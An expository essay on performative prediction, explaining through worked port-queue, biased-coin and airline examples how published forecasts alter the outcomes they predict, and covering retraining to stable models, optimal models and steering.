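# When AI forecasts change the systems they forecast

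## How a forecast can change its own outcome

A forecast is performative when it causally affects the outcome it predicts. Forecasts of prices, orders, queues and elections are often performative, because readers act on them and those actions are part of what was forecast. Weather forecasts mostly are not, because publishing one doesn't change whether it rains. Economic sociologists used the term "performativity" before computer scientists did. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) traces the idea to Michel Callon, who argued that economic theories help constitute markets, and to Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo's study of the Black–Scholes–Merton option pricing model, which "made itself true" by shaping how traders behaved.

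Decision-support AI is software that forecasts demand, delays or prices and then recommends or takes an action. Its forecasts can therefore change the outcomes they predict. Machine learning usually assumes that no model's predictions can alter the source of the data, as *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) points out. A model that places a retailer's orders or a fund's trades may violate that assumption from its first day in use.

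A self-fulfilling forecast moves the outcome towards what it predicts. The sociologist Robert Merton coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 for a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. His example, as Michael Biggs recounts in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), was an invented bank run: depositors hear that a bank will fail, withdraw their money, and the bank fails. A predicted shortage can come about the same way in a supply chain. Suppose a purchasing system forecasts that a component will run short in March. Manufacturers who see the forecast double their orders in January, and by February the distributors have none left. A forecast does not guarantee the event it predicts, but *Price as Focal Point* (2026), a paper on prediction markets, says that a public forecast can change behaviour in ways that make the predicted outcome more probable.

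A self-negating forecast moves the outcome away from what it predicted. Ludwig von Mises, in *The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science*, imagined people being told in May that a boom would last until December. They try to sell before then, and the boom ends early. Similarly, if enough traders believe that a share now priced at 100 will be at 105 tomorrow, they buy it today until it costs about 105, so the price does not rise tomorrow. *Markets Are Not Random, They Are Hard to Predict* (2026) argues more generally that trading on an exploitable pattern removes the pattern. In freight, a warning of long queues at a port can shorten them by keeping lorries away.

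### Morgenstern's objection

The Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later wrote the founding book of game theory with John von Neumann, argued that self-negation ruined economic forecasting altogether. He wrote most of his book on the subject, *Wirtschaftsprognose* (1928), at Harvard, where a commercial forecasting service was trying to predict the business cycle from a set of statistical curves.

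Morgenstern's book makes several arguments against forecasting, and Robert Leonard (2010), in *Von Neumann, Morgenstern, and the Creation of Game Theory*, says that he contradicted himself in making them. Morgenstern argued that economic samples were too small and too mixed for statistical induction, and that the mechanisms behind the business cycle lacked the regularity that prediction needs. He also argued that consumers would form expectations from a published forecast and, by reacting, make it false. Unlike an astronomer's prediction, an economist's can change what it predicts. Only this last argument concerns performativity, and it is the one that lasted. Morgenstern wrote that a widely accepted forecast "sets up reactions which doom it to failure" (quoted in Walter Friedman's *Fortune Tellers*, 2014).

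If a forecaster adjusts a forecast for the public's reaction, the public reacts to the adjusted forecast too. That forecast then needs adjusting in turn, and there seems to be no end to the process. Morgenstern compared this to Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty each trying to guess the other's next move while knowing that the other is doing the same.

This argument doesn't show that the forecast will be wrong, because a forecast can change an outcome and still match it. The forecast is bound to be wrong only if the outcome would differ from any forecast that could be made.

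### When a published forecast comes true

Grunberg and Modigliani studied how forecasts affect prices in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954). In the same year, Herbert Simon published a paper on election polls, which may draw voters towards the leading candidate or towards the underdog. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private forecasts, which the forecaster keeps secret and which therefore don't influence events, from public forecasts, which can. They then asked when a public forecast will come true even though it has altered events.

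The answer runs through the response function, the rule that gives the outcome produced by each possible published forecast. Take an invented port. If nobody publishes anything, every haulier turns up and the queue is 10 days long. A port authority now publishes a predicted queue of f days, and each predicted day keeps enough hauliers away to shorten the real queue by half a day. The response function is

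R(f) = 10 − 0.5f.

The correct private forecast is 10 days. Once published, it produces a queue of 5. If the authority corrects itself and publishes 5, more lorries come and the queue is 7.5 days; if it publishes 7.5, the queue is 6.25. So far this is Morgenstern's regress. But the authority could have asked at the outset which forecast equals its own result:

f = 10 − 0.5f, so 1.5f = 10, so f ≈ 6.67.

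A published forecast of 6.67 days keeps away 3.33 days' worth of lorries and leaves a queue of 6.67 days, as predicted. No other forecast comes true. If the forecast is f days, the actual queue minus the forecast is 10 − 1.5f, which falls steadily as f rises and is zero only at 6.67. Any forecast below 6.67 is therefore too low (publishing 6 leads to a queue of 7), and any forecast above it is too high (publishing 8 leads to a queue of 6).

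Let R(f) be the outcome that results from forecast f, with both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If R is continuous, at least one forecast would come true, whatever the formula for R. The argument can be drawn in a square, with the forecast along the bottom and the resulting outcome up the side. Forecasts that come true lie on the diagonal from the lower left corner to the upper right. The curve of R starts on the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, on or below it. Because the curve has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal. In symbols, let g(f) = R(f) − f. Then g(0) = R(0) ≥ 0 and g(1) = R(1) − 1 ≤ 0, so by the intermediate value theorem there is a forecast f\* where g(f\*) = 0, which means R(f\*) = f\*. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the result to forecasts of several quantities at once.

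A correct public forecast exists whenever the outcome stays within bounds and the response function is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast makes only a small change in the outcome. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded, too optimistically, that the main difficulties left in predicting social events were those of private prediction.

### What the theorem leaves open

Knowing that a correct forecast exists does not tell the forecaster what it is. To find it, the forecaster has to know the response function R, and *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) stresses that R depends on how far people believe the forecast. If only half the hauliers pay attention, the port's response function becomes 10 − 0.25f and the correct forecast is 8 days. If the port authority still publishes 6.67, the queue will be about 8.3 days. Old records may not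 help either, because years of ten-day queues from before the port published anything are compatible with a strong reaction, a weak one or none at all. *Algometrics* (Schmitt, 2026) proves a similar result for algorithmic markets, where data gathered while nobody acted on the forecasts cannot be used to determine how large the forecaster's error will be once somebody does.

Grunberg and Modigliani's theorem concerns a forecast that comes true when published, with no failed forecasts before it. Such a forecast exists even where repeated corrections would never converge. The philosopher Roger Buck had read the theorem as a promise that a forecaster who keeps publishing and correcting will eventually succeed, which *Reflexive Prediction* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1965) called a tempting mistake. Whether corrections converge matters a great deal for repeated retraining, the usual practice in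 machine learning. A slightly wrong forecast can also do lasting harm. Palacio-Vera cites 1964 work by Rothschild on a farm commodity whose growers plan ahead based on the expected price. Under suitable conditions, a perfect public forecast lets the price settle, while an imperfect one keeps it from ever doing so.

Continuity can also fail. Suppose the hauliers' routing software diverts lorries whenever the forecast exceeds 6 days. A forecast above 6 days then produces a 4-day queue, and any other forecast produces a 10-day queue, so no forecast comes true. Rules with a cut-off are common in automated systems. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that, under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster relies on a very narrow class of data.

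*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) describes a method that avoids the search problem and works even when the response function has breaks. The forecaster publishes a forecast, records what follows, and lets an algorithm adjust the forecasting rule after every round. The finished forecaster then picks at random among the rules used along the way. Its forecasts match outcomes on average, with an error that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of rounds, but individual forecasts can still be far off. At the port with the cut-off, an authority could publish 6 days a third of the time and slightly over 6 the rest. The queue would average 6 days, as forecast, but each time it would be either 10 or 4.

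There can also be more than one correct forecast. Palacio-Vera divides people into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. Drivers choosing between two roads are hermits, and depositors who fear a bank run are trackers. If everyone is a tracker, any forecast that everyone believes comes true, whether it is of calm or collapse. The forecaster then in effect chooses the outcome, and even a perfect record of accuracy is no evidence that the choice was good.

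Even when only one forecast is correct, it may be a poor one. Perdomo constructs an event whose probability is always 0.01 above the published forecast when that forecast is 0.5 or less, and 0.01 below it otherwise. A forecaster who alternates at random between 0.5 and slightly more is correct on average, but has the largest expected squared error of any available forecaster, about 0.25. Publishing 0 or 1 misstates the probability by 0.01 but makes the outcome nearly certain, which lowers the expected squared error to 0.01. Lowering error this way, by changing the outcome rather than predicting it better, is called steering. The port's forecaster faces a similar but more practical temptation, since the honest forecast leaves a queue of 6.67 days and a false forecast of 10 days would cut it to 5.

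Morgenstern was wrong that a public forecast must defeat itself, but he was closer to the truth about how hard it is to publish one that does not.

### One forecaster or many

The discussion so far concerns a single forecaster that changes the outcome it predicts. Suppose instead that ten routing services replace the port authority, each advising a tenth of the hauliers, and that the queue is 10 days minus 0.05 times the sum of their forecasts in days. A service that raises its forecast by a day shortens the queue by a little over an hour, so it can reasonably ignore its own influence.

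Suppose all ten then license the same model. When that model's forecast rises by a day, the queue falls by half a day, even though each service has no more influence than before. If each service is typically off by 2 days, independently of the others, the errors largely cancel and shift the queue by about a third of a day, whereas the same 2-day error in all ten shifts it by a full day.

The influence of one forecaster and the common movement of many actors are separate problems, and solving one can leave the other unsolved. A service that knew its own effect to the minute could still be wrong because nine others acted on the same signal. Schmitt shows how this can mislead a buyer of forecasting models. When many actors hold or trade the same positions because their signals are similar, which is called crowding, the model with the smaller error on historical data can have the larger error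 in use.

Forecasts can also make many actors move together without being published. A trading firm keeps its forecasts secret, but its orders still move the price, and if fifty firms have secretly reached the same forecast, their orders arrive together. For AI systems that act, the important distinction is therefore whether anyone or anything acts on the forecast, rather than the 1954 distinction between private and public forecasts.

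### Five views, and the facts that divide them

There are five main views on how decision-support AI should account for its own influence.

- Retrain the model on the data that its own use produces, and go on until its forecasts fit the world they help to make.
- Choose the forecast by the results it brings about, whether the aim is a small error or a short queue.
- Forecast each course of action separately (the queue if the port diverts lorries, the queue if it does not) and leave the choice to whoever is responsible for it.
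- Limit how many decisions rest on the same forecast, since the danger lies in common movement more than in any one model.
- Assume that most forecasts change little, aim for ordinary accuracy, and make special provision only where someone has measured a real effect.

These views differ on three questions of fact. The first is how much a forecast influences the outcome, which is hard to isolate because people respond to many signals at once. *Price as Focal Point* makes this point about election markets, whose prices reach donors and journalists alongside polls and news coverage. If the influence is usually tiny, the last view is right in most cases. The second is whether acting on forecasts amplifies swings in orders and prices, as in the bullwhip effect, where orders vary more than sales and vary more the further a firm is from the final customer. The third is whether AI systems behave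 more alike than the people they replace. The case for limiting reliance on a shared forecast depends heavily on this similarity and on episodes such as the flash crash of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes.

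## Retrain until the forecast fits the world it produces

On the first of the five views, forecasters don't have to work out how people react to a forecast. A port authority whose forecasts keep hauliers away can publish one, record the queue that follows, fit its next forecast to the new record and publish again. Many organisations already retrain their models regularly because data drift for many reasons, and the same routine can deal with drift that the model itself has caused. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which shares its title with a later survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, founded the machine-learning study of the subject. It proposed treating retraining as a way to reach an equilibrium instead of an endless series of corrections to keep up with changing data.

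Retraining works well for the port from the previous section, where a forecast of f days produces a queue of 10 − 0.5f days. If the authority first forecasts 10 days and then keeps publishing the latest queue as its next forecast, its forecasts move to 5, 7.5, 6.25 and 6.875, approaching 6.67, the only forecast that comes true. Each forecast is half as far from 6.67 as the one before, on the opposite side, and after seven corrections the forecast is within an hour of it. The authority doesn't need to know that each predicted day shortens the queue by half a day.

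### What a stable model is

A real forecasting model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters and written together as θ. The port's model might start from an average queue and add something for each ship due and for bad weather. For each θ, the distribution map, D, gives the distribution of data that the world produces while that model is in use. It extends the 1954 response function from a single outcome to all the data, since a model can change which lorries turn up as well as how long they wait. The basic theory assumes that a given model produces the same distribution whenever it is deployed. That assumption would fail if hauliers learned to distrust the forecast.

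Sensitivity measures how far the data can shift when the model changes. A distribution map has sensitivity ε if, for any two models θ and θ′,

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖.

The right-hand side is ε times the distance between the two sets of parameters. W is the earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a heap of earth, W is the smallest average distance the earth has to travel to turn one heap into the other. If the port's model is a single number, f, then ε is 0.5, because raising the forecast by a day moves the queue by half a day. An ε of zero means the model has no influence.

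The next ingredient is a loss, ℓ(z; θ), which scores model θ on a data point z, for instance by the square of its error. A model's performative risk is its expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

Here θ appears twice, once in the score and once in the data. A stable model θ\* is the best choice when only the score can vary and the data stay as θ\* has made them:

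θ\* minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)] over all θ, with z drawn from D(θ\*).

If you collect data while θ\* is in use and fit a new model to them, you get θ\* again. This stability differs from optimality, which means having the lowest performative risk of all available models. Stability is also a weaker condition than the 1954 idea of a forecast that comes true. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out, a machine-learning model may be too simple to predict perfectly even if its predictions are kept secret, and a stable model only has to be the best of its kind on the data collected while it is in use.

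### When retraining settles

Repeated risk minimisation is the formal version of what the port authority did.

1. Put a first model, θ₀, into use.
2. Collect the data that the world produces under it, drawn from D(θ₀).
3. Find the parameters with the smallest average loss on those data, and call them θ₁.
4. Replace θ₀ with θ₁ and return to step 2.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that this settles under three conditions. The loss must be γ-strongly convex, which means that, plotted against the parameters, it is a bowl that curves upwards at least as steeply as γ everywhere. It must be β-smooth, so that moving a data point by one unit changes the slope of the bowl by at most β. And the sensitivity ε must be less than γ/β. There is then exactly one stable model, and after k rounds of retraining

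‖θₖ − θ\*‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)ᵏ ‖θ₀ − θ\*‖.

The proof compares two models over one round of retraining. If their parameters are a distance d apart, the data they produce differ by at most εd, by the definition of sensitivity. That difference changes the slope of the bowl by at most βεd. Because the bowl's curvature is at least γ, its lowest point moves by at most the change in slope divided by γ, so the two newly fitted models are at most (εβ/γ)d apart. If εβ/γ is less than 1, every round brings any two models closer together. Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that exactly one model is left unchanged by retraining, and that retraining converges to it from any starting point. For squared error at the port, γ/β is 1 and ε is 0.5, which is why the miss halved each time.

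Now suppose hauliers react more strongly, so that the queue is 10 − 1.2f days. A forecast of 4.55 days would still come true. The authority starts close to it, at 5, and then publishes each queue as its next forecast. The queues are 4, 5.2, 3.76 and 5.49 days, and each miss is 1.2 times the last. After about a dozen rounds, the forecast is so high that no lorries come. The authority then forecasts zero, every lorry comes, and from there the queue alternates between 10 days and zero.

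All three conditions are necessary. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues give an example with a straight-line loss, which has no curvature, where the best fit jumps forever between the two ends of its range, however weak the model's influence. Cut-offs can also keep retraining from settling. At the port where routing software has a 6-day cut-off, retraining alternates between forecasts of 10 days and 4 days. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that such jumps commonly arise wherever decision-makers act on a threshold. Strong convexity is also a demanding condition, since neural network losses generally lack it.

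Even when all the conditions hold, retraining only approaches the stable model. In practice, developers stop once the updates are small enough, according to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field.

### Strong influence

The theorem guarantees convergence below the threshold, but forecasts can also converge above it. The port with the strong reaction settles if the authority moves its forecast only halfway towards each new queue. After a forecast of 5 days, the queue is 4 days, so the authority publishes 4.5. The queue is then 4.6 days, so it publishes 4.55, and the forecast and the queue roughly match. Moving halfway works because the forecast is self-negating, so full corrections overshoot. Smaller steps don't help when a forecast of the same strength is self-fulfilling. If every extra unit of predicted demand caused 1.2 extra units of orders, orders would rise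 faster than the forecast however cautiously the forecaster raised it.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, makes the most ambitious case for retraining under strong influence. He thinks that influence is often large in practice, but that retraining should settle anyway because most outcomes contain some part that the model doesn't affect. On a video platform, for example, recommending a video raises the time people spend watching it but doesn't change its quality. Suppose the average outcome is this stable signal plus b times the forecast. Retraining on squared error then converges only if b lies between −1 and 1. This fits the port example, where retraining converges in the first version (b = −0.5) but not in the second (b = −1.2). If the developer adds a penalty on large forecasts, with weight δ, the range widens to between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ, so a heavy enough penalty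 makes retraining converge for any b.

The penalty leaves the forecast inaccurate. With δ at 0.5, the strongly reacting port settles on a forecast of 3.7 days, but the queue is about 5.6 days. In Hardt's basic model, the penalised forecasts are all too low or too high by the same factor, so their order and proportions stay the same. That may be enough for ranking videos, but a port or a warehouse needs the actual values to be right.

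Hardt shows how to recover the level by calculating b from two rounds of retraining. When the port's forecast fell from 5 to 4, the queue rose from 4 to 5.2, so b is −1.2, the signal is 10 days and the authority can forecast 10/2.2, or 4.55, without further retraining. The calculation assumes exact averages and a straight-line response that stays the same from round to round. Noise can ruin the estimate. If chance adds a day to the first queue and takes a day off the second, the estimate of b is +0.8, and the authority would conclude that its forecasts are self-fulfilling. Calculating b also requires the authority to model the response, and avoiding that was the main attraction of the first view.

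Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, avoid the threshold by letting the forecaster draw a model at random from a fixed set each time. They call the usual restrictions on a model's influence "patently false in practice". Without those restrictions, a single stable model may not exist, and if one does, finding it can belong to a class of fixed-point problems with no known fast method. A random mixture of models is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data the mixture produced. If the loss is convex, a stable mixture exists for any distribution map.

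They can also be found with few deployments, roughly d × log(1/τ) for a model with d parameters and a tolerance of τ. With ten parameters and a tolerance of a thousandth, that is about 70, leaving aside constants and smaller factors. Farina and Perdomo remark that a large platform might deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year, so even this small model could take a couple of years. The method is impractical for a network with a million parameters. Farina and Perdomo also prove that when the tolerance is very tight, the worst cases need about d × log(1/τ) deployments.

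A stable mixture offers its users only a modest benefit. The randomised forecasts at the port with the cut-off are a stable mixture. No fixed forecast would have done better on the same records, but each randomised forecast still misses by either 2 or 4 days.

### How often to deploy

A developer can update a model without deploying it, and only deployment changes the data. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) compares two deployment policies. Under greedy deployment, the developer updates the model after every observation and deploys each new version immediately. Under lazy deployment, the developer makes many updates on data from the version still in use, then deploys the result.

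Their running example is a service that predicts the length of a drive from the weather. Suppose the trip takes 30 minutes in the dry and rain adds 10, but each extra minute of predicted delay keeps enough drivers away to save a quarter of a minute. The stable model predicts 8 extra minutes for rain, because that forecast keeps enough drivers away to cut the delay from 10 minutes to 8. A greedy service would revise its published times after every trip, while a lazy one would wait until it had seen a run of dry and wet days.

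Both policies reach the stable model if ε is below γ/β, but they need different numbers of observations and deployments. To cut the squared distance from the stable model to a hundredth of its value, greedy deployment needs about a hundred times as many observations and deployments. One version of lazy deployment needs only ten times as many deployments but about a thousand times as many observations. A company with plenty of data and a slow release process would choose the lazy version.

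In Mendler-Dünner and colleagues' simulations, greedy deployment did better when the model's influence was weak, and lazy deployment did better when it was strong. One simulation used 18,357 borrower records and had applicants alter their details to get a better credit score. The theory guaranteed convergence there only when ε, the strength of the influence, was below about 0.01. Lazy deployment still approached the stable model at an ε of 100, much faster than greedy deployment did, so the theoretical limit is evidently conservative, at least for that simulator.

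### Learning from people the model has already changed

The retraining described so far uses data from everyone the model affects, but companies often try a model on some of their users first. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) considers a navigation company that tests and retrains a route-prediction model on drivers in San Francisco, then releases it to the whole Bay Area. The test drivers have reacted to the model, so they are no longer a fair sample of the other drivers.

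Rodemann and colleagues prove upper limits on how much worse the model can do than the best available one. One part of these limits comes from ordinary sampling error and shrinks as the sample grows. A second part grows with m/n, where n is the number of people in the sample and m is the largest number whose data change in any round of retraining. It also grows with the number of rounds, exponentially if people's reactions and the model's adjustments are strong enough. They conclude that there is a trade-off between changing people and learning from them. In the worst case, the San Francisco drivers make the forecasts come true while drivers elsewhere do the opposite, and the company finds out only after the release.

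Their practical advice runs against the first view because, of all the versions trained on the test group, the one fitted before anybody had reacted has the tightest guaranteed limit on its error. The later rounds are still useful, because they show how many people react and so help to predict the shift that the full release will cause. The first version may not be the most accurate, since the limit can rise in later rounds while the actual error falls. A company that retrains on its whole population after release is also back in the setting of the 2020 theorem.

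Rodemann and colleagues illustrated the limits with German employment records. Of 60,147 people who lost a job in 2012, 1,816 (3 per cent) had at least one recorded characteristic change within 14 days. With 95 per cent probability, a model retrained on these data would have an error at most 0.3 above its training error, on a scale where guessing fifty-fifty scores 0.69. Sampling accounted for 0.01 of that 0.3 and the changed records for the other 0.29. The records don't include any forecasts job centres made at the time, so the exercise shows how the formula behaves but doesn't measure a real effect.

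### Settling on the wrong model

Convergence is useful only if the stable model is a good one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the worst available model. In a simple version, the model is one number θ between −1 and 1, the outcome is z = 0.8θ, and the loss is ½θ² − θz. Retraining on data from the current model sets the new θ equal to z, which is 0.8 times the old θ. Starting from 1, the model moves to 0.8, then 0.64, and so on towards zero. Its performative risk is ½θ² − 0.8θ² = −0.3θ², so the loss rises from −0.30 to −0.19 to −0.12 and on towards 0, its highest possible value. All the conditions of the convergence theorem hold, since ε is 0.8, which is less than γ/β = 1. The same thing happens for any ε between half of γ/β and γ/β itself, and with a wider range of models the gap between the stable model and the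 best one can be arbitrarily large.

The loss in this example, ½(θ − z)² − ½z², is unusual for a forecaster. It is half the squared error minus a reward for outcomes far from zero. When someone fits a model to data already collected, z is fixed, so the reward doesn't affect which model is best. Once the model is in use, it changes z, and the reward largely determines which model is best. With squared error alone, the best model would have been zero. The counterexample therefore matters most to organisations that care about the outcome as well as the forecast, such as ports, retailers and trading firms.

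Pure accuracy is not safe either. In Perdomo's example from the previous section, the forecaster that was correct on average had the largest squared error available. Perdomo used the example to make a more general point about tests that check whether a forecaster's errors average out to zero on some set of occasions, such as wet days or days with a high forecast. He proved that a forecaster can always learn to pass any feasible collection of these tests, however the forecasts affect events. For yes-or-no events, a forecaster that passes a suitable collection is also stable.

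The forecaster in the example, who alternates between a half and slightly more, passes every test that doesn't depend on the tiny difference between those two numbers. The event behaves like a fair coin, as forecast, and the records would show no sign that the forecasts had any influence. But the forecasts explain none of the variation in what happens, and a user who has to prepare for one result or the other learns nothing from them.

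These cases are constructed, but airlines have met something similar in selling seats. Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello analysed it in a 2004 conference paper, *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, which became a 2006 journal article of the same name. An airline that sells full-fare and discount tickets holds back some seats for full-fare passengers. It sets the number of these seats, called the protection level, by forecasting full-fare demand from past full-fare sales. Some travellers will pay the full fare, but only when the discount tickets have gone. If the airline holds back too few seats, these travellers buy discount tickets and full-fare sales fall. The airline then lowers its forecast, holds back fewer seats on the next flight, and sells even fewer full-fare tickets.

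Their numerical example has 100 seats, a full fare of 1 and a discount fare of 0.7. On average, 50 people arrive who will buy only discount tickets, then 50 who will buy either, then 50 who will buy only full-fare ones. The best protection level is 95. The airline wrongly believes that 75 customers will buy only discount tickets, 75 will buy only full-fare ones and none will buy either, so the standard formula gives a protection level of 70. That mistake alone would reduce revenue only from about 96 to about 91 a flight, but the airline loses much more when it learns from its sales. Because discount tickets sell out, it can hardly ever sell more full-fare tickets than the seats it held back, so its sales records can lower the forecast but almost never raise it. In ten simulated runs, starting from a protection level of 100 and updating over 2,000 flights, the level fell towards zero, the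 worst possible value. At zero, the first two groups take nearly the whole plane at the discount fare, so revenue is about 70 and the airline's forecast of almost no full-fare sales is accurate.

The evidence for this effect is mathematics and simulation, though Kleywegt and colleagues say some practitioners already knew of it. The researchers attribute it to the airline's incorrect model of its customers, and a supporter of retraining can fairly do the same. An airline that recorded which fares were on offer at each sale could estimate how many full-fare passengers it was losing to discounts. But it would then be modelling the response to its own decisions, which retraining was supposed to make unnecessary.

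Warehouse stock can spiral down in the same way. When a product runs out, sales stop but demand continues, so a forecast based on sales is too low. The next order is smaller, and the product runs out sooner. *Censored Data Forecasting* (2024) shows this decline in a standard forecasting model, but calls it unrealistic because any inventory manager would correct the forecast by judgement. That correction is less certain when software places the orders.

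### What the defenders can answer

The best reply is that we can check whether a model is stable, but usually not whether it is optimal. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe checking stability by collecting data under current conditions, fitting the best model to them, and seeing whether the model in use does as well. This requires no experiments or guesses about how the world would react to a different model. Showing that a model is optimal would require knowing what data every other model would have produced, and records made under one model don't generally contain that information.

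The second part of the reply is that stable and optimal models differ little when the forecast has weak influence. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that their parameters differ by at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most that the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. They illustrate the difference with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. In a version where the forecaster starts with moderately useful information (a true bias of 0.2 either way from a half) and each unit of θ shifts the coin's probability by 0.05, the stable model has an expected squared error of 0.2057 and the optimal model 0.2056. With four times the influence, the errors are 0.188 and 0.183. Few organisations would pay for experiments on live customers to close either gap.

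Miller and colleagues object that L is often so large that the limit is useless. In their own example, once ε exceeds half of γ/β, the theorem allows a distance greater than that from zero to the edge of the range, where the best models are. They are right when the forecast's effect is strong, but the limit is still useful when the effect is weak.

The reply therefore depends on knowing that the forecasts' influence is weak, which the stability check doesn't show. An airline that holds back no seats would pass the check after every flight. Early rounds of retraining provide some evidence of the influence, because the forecasts are still changing and the outcomes may change with them. Once retraining settles, the forecasts barely change between rounds, so new records no longer show how strongly outcomes would respond to a larger change.

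## Choose the forecast by the results it brings about

The second view is that publishing a forecast is an action, like setting a price or closing a lane, and that forecasters should choose their forecasts by the consequences. A port authority whose forecasts keep lorries away affects the queue even if it doesn't intend to. Retraining does not account for this effect in advance, and it led the airline in the previous section to hold back almost no seats for full-fare passengers. If the airline had first worked out how travellers would respond to each protection level, it would have held back about 95 seats and continued to do so.

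Miller and colleagues locate the difference in the slope of the performative risk, a model's expected loss on the data its own use produces. A small change to the parameters θ alters this risk in two ways, because the new model scores the same data differently and also produces different data. In symbols,

slope of PR(θ) = E[∇ℓ(z; θ)] + E[ℓ(z; θ) ∇log p(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

Here ∇ is the rate of change as θ changes, and p(z; θ) is the probability of data point z when model θ is in use. Retraining stops changing θ where the first term is zero. The lowest performative risk normally lies where the two terms cancel. Calculating the second term requires knowing how the data respond to the model.

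### The forecaster moves first

An optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all available models:

θ minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)] over all θ, with z drawn from D(θ).

The data here change with every θ considered, unlike in the definition of a stable model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower sees it before replying. The textbook case is a large manufacturer that announces its output before a smaller rival decides how much to make. In forecasting, the forecaster leads by putting a model into use, and the public follows. Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, add that the comparison treats the data as the public's best reply to the model, given goals the theory doesn't specify.

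With a stable model, the forecaster and the public each respond best to the other. The public's reaction to the model produces the data, and the model is the best fit to those data. A forecaster who moves first and anticipates the public's reaction could always choose that same model, so an optimal model never has a higher performative risk than a stable one. It can have a lower risk because the forecaster may commit to a model that isn't the best fit to the data it produces.

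### A coin that follows the forecast

A biased-coin example from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues shows how a worse-fitting forecast can have a smaller error. Before each toss, the forecaster sees a feature x, either +1 or −1, and gives the chance of heads as 0.5 + θx. The true chance is 0.5 + 0.1x + 0.3θx. The 0.1 is the bias that the forecast doesn't affect, and the 0.3 is how strongly the forecast influences the coin. The two cases are symmetric, so we can follow just x = +1.

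The stable model's forecast equals the true chance, so 0.5 + θ = 0.6 + 0.3θ, which gives θ = 0.143 and a forecast of 0.643.

The optimal model minimizes the expected squared error, which is p(1 − p) + (p − f)², where f is the forecast and p is the true chance. The first term comes from the coin's randomness and is largest for a fair coin. The second comes from misstating the chance. Substituting the formulas for p and f gives 0.25 − 0.2θ + 0.4θ², which is lowest at θ = 0.25.

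| Model | Forecast | True chance | Error from randomness | Error from misstating the chance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.643 | 0.643 | 0.230 | 0 | 0.230 |
| Optimal | 0.750 | 0.675 | 0.219 | 0.006 | 0.225 |

The optimal model overstates the chance of heads by 7.5 percentage points. The overstatement adds some error, but it removes more by making the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. This is steering because the lower error comes from changing the coin.

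Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate steering from ordinary learning with an identity. If φ is the model now in use and Risk(θ, D) is the expected loss of model θ on data D, then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first term is the new model's error on existing data, and the bracket is how much that error changes because using the model changes the data. Suppose the stable coin model is in use and someone proposes the optimal one. The optimal model has a higher error on existing records, 0.241 against 0.230, but its effect on the coin then lowers its error by 0.016.

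Ordinary retraining would also undo the optimal model. With that model in use, heads come up 67.5 per cent of the time when x is +1, so the next fitted forecast would be 0.675, the one after that about 0.65, and later ones would approach 0.643. A company that wants to keep an optimal model has to stop retraining it in the usual way.

The optimal forecast exaggerates more when its influence is stronger. As the 0.3 in the formula rises towards 0.4, the optimal forecast approaches certainty, although heads come up only about 80 per cent of the time. If the influence is self-negating, with the 0.3 changed to −0.3, the optimal model understates the chance of heads. It forecasts 0.563 when the true chance is 0.581, because a higher forecast would move the true chance closer to 0.5.

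### Learning how people respond

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* points out that a forecaster who can accurately simulate how a system responds to forecasts can search for the optimal model without experimenting in the real world. Most forecasters can't simulate the response accurately, so they have to experiment.

At the port where a forecast of f days produces a queue of 10 − 0.5f days, suppose the authority wants a short queue as well as an accurate forecast. It sets a penalty equal to the square of the forecast error in days, plus 6 for each day of queue. The forecast that comes true, 6.67 days, has a penalty of 40. A forecast of 7.33 days produces a queue of 6.33 days and has the lowest possible penalty, 1 + 38 = 39. Retraining would keep the forecast at 6.67 days, because a penalty that depends only on the queue, like the reward in Miller and colleagues' earlier example, doesn't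 affect which forecast best fits past records.

The simplest way to look for a better forecast is to try small changes. The authority publishes forecasts slightly above and below its current one and moves toward the one with the lower performative risk. Around 6.67, a forecast of 6.77 has a risk of 39.72 and one of 6.57 has a risk of 40.32, so the authority moves up. It needs to know only the risk at each trial forecast. But because the method follows the slope, it can settle in a dip that is not the lowest. Miller and colleagues proved that the performative risk is convex, which rules this out, when the sensitivity ε is at most γ/2β, half the limit for retraining, and the data meet a condition on how they change from one model to another. With squared error, the risk is also convex for some simple responses, such as an outcome that shifts linearly with the forecast, however strong the forecast's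 influence.

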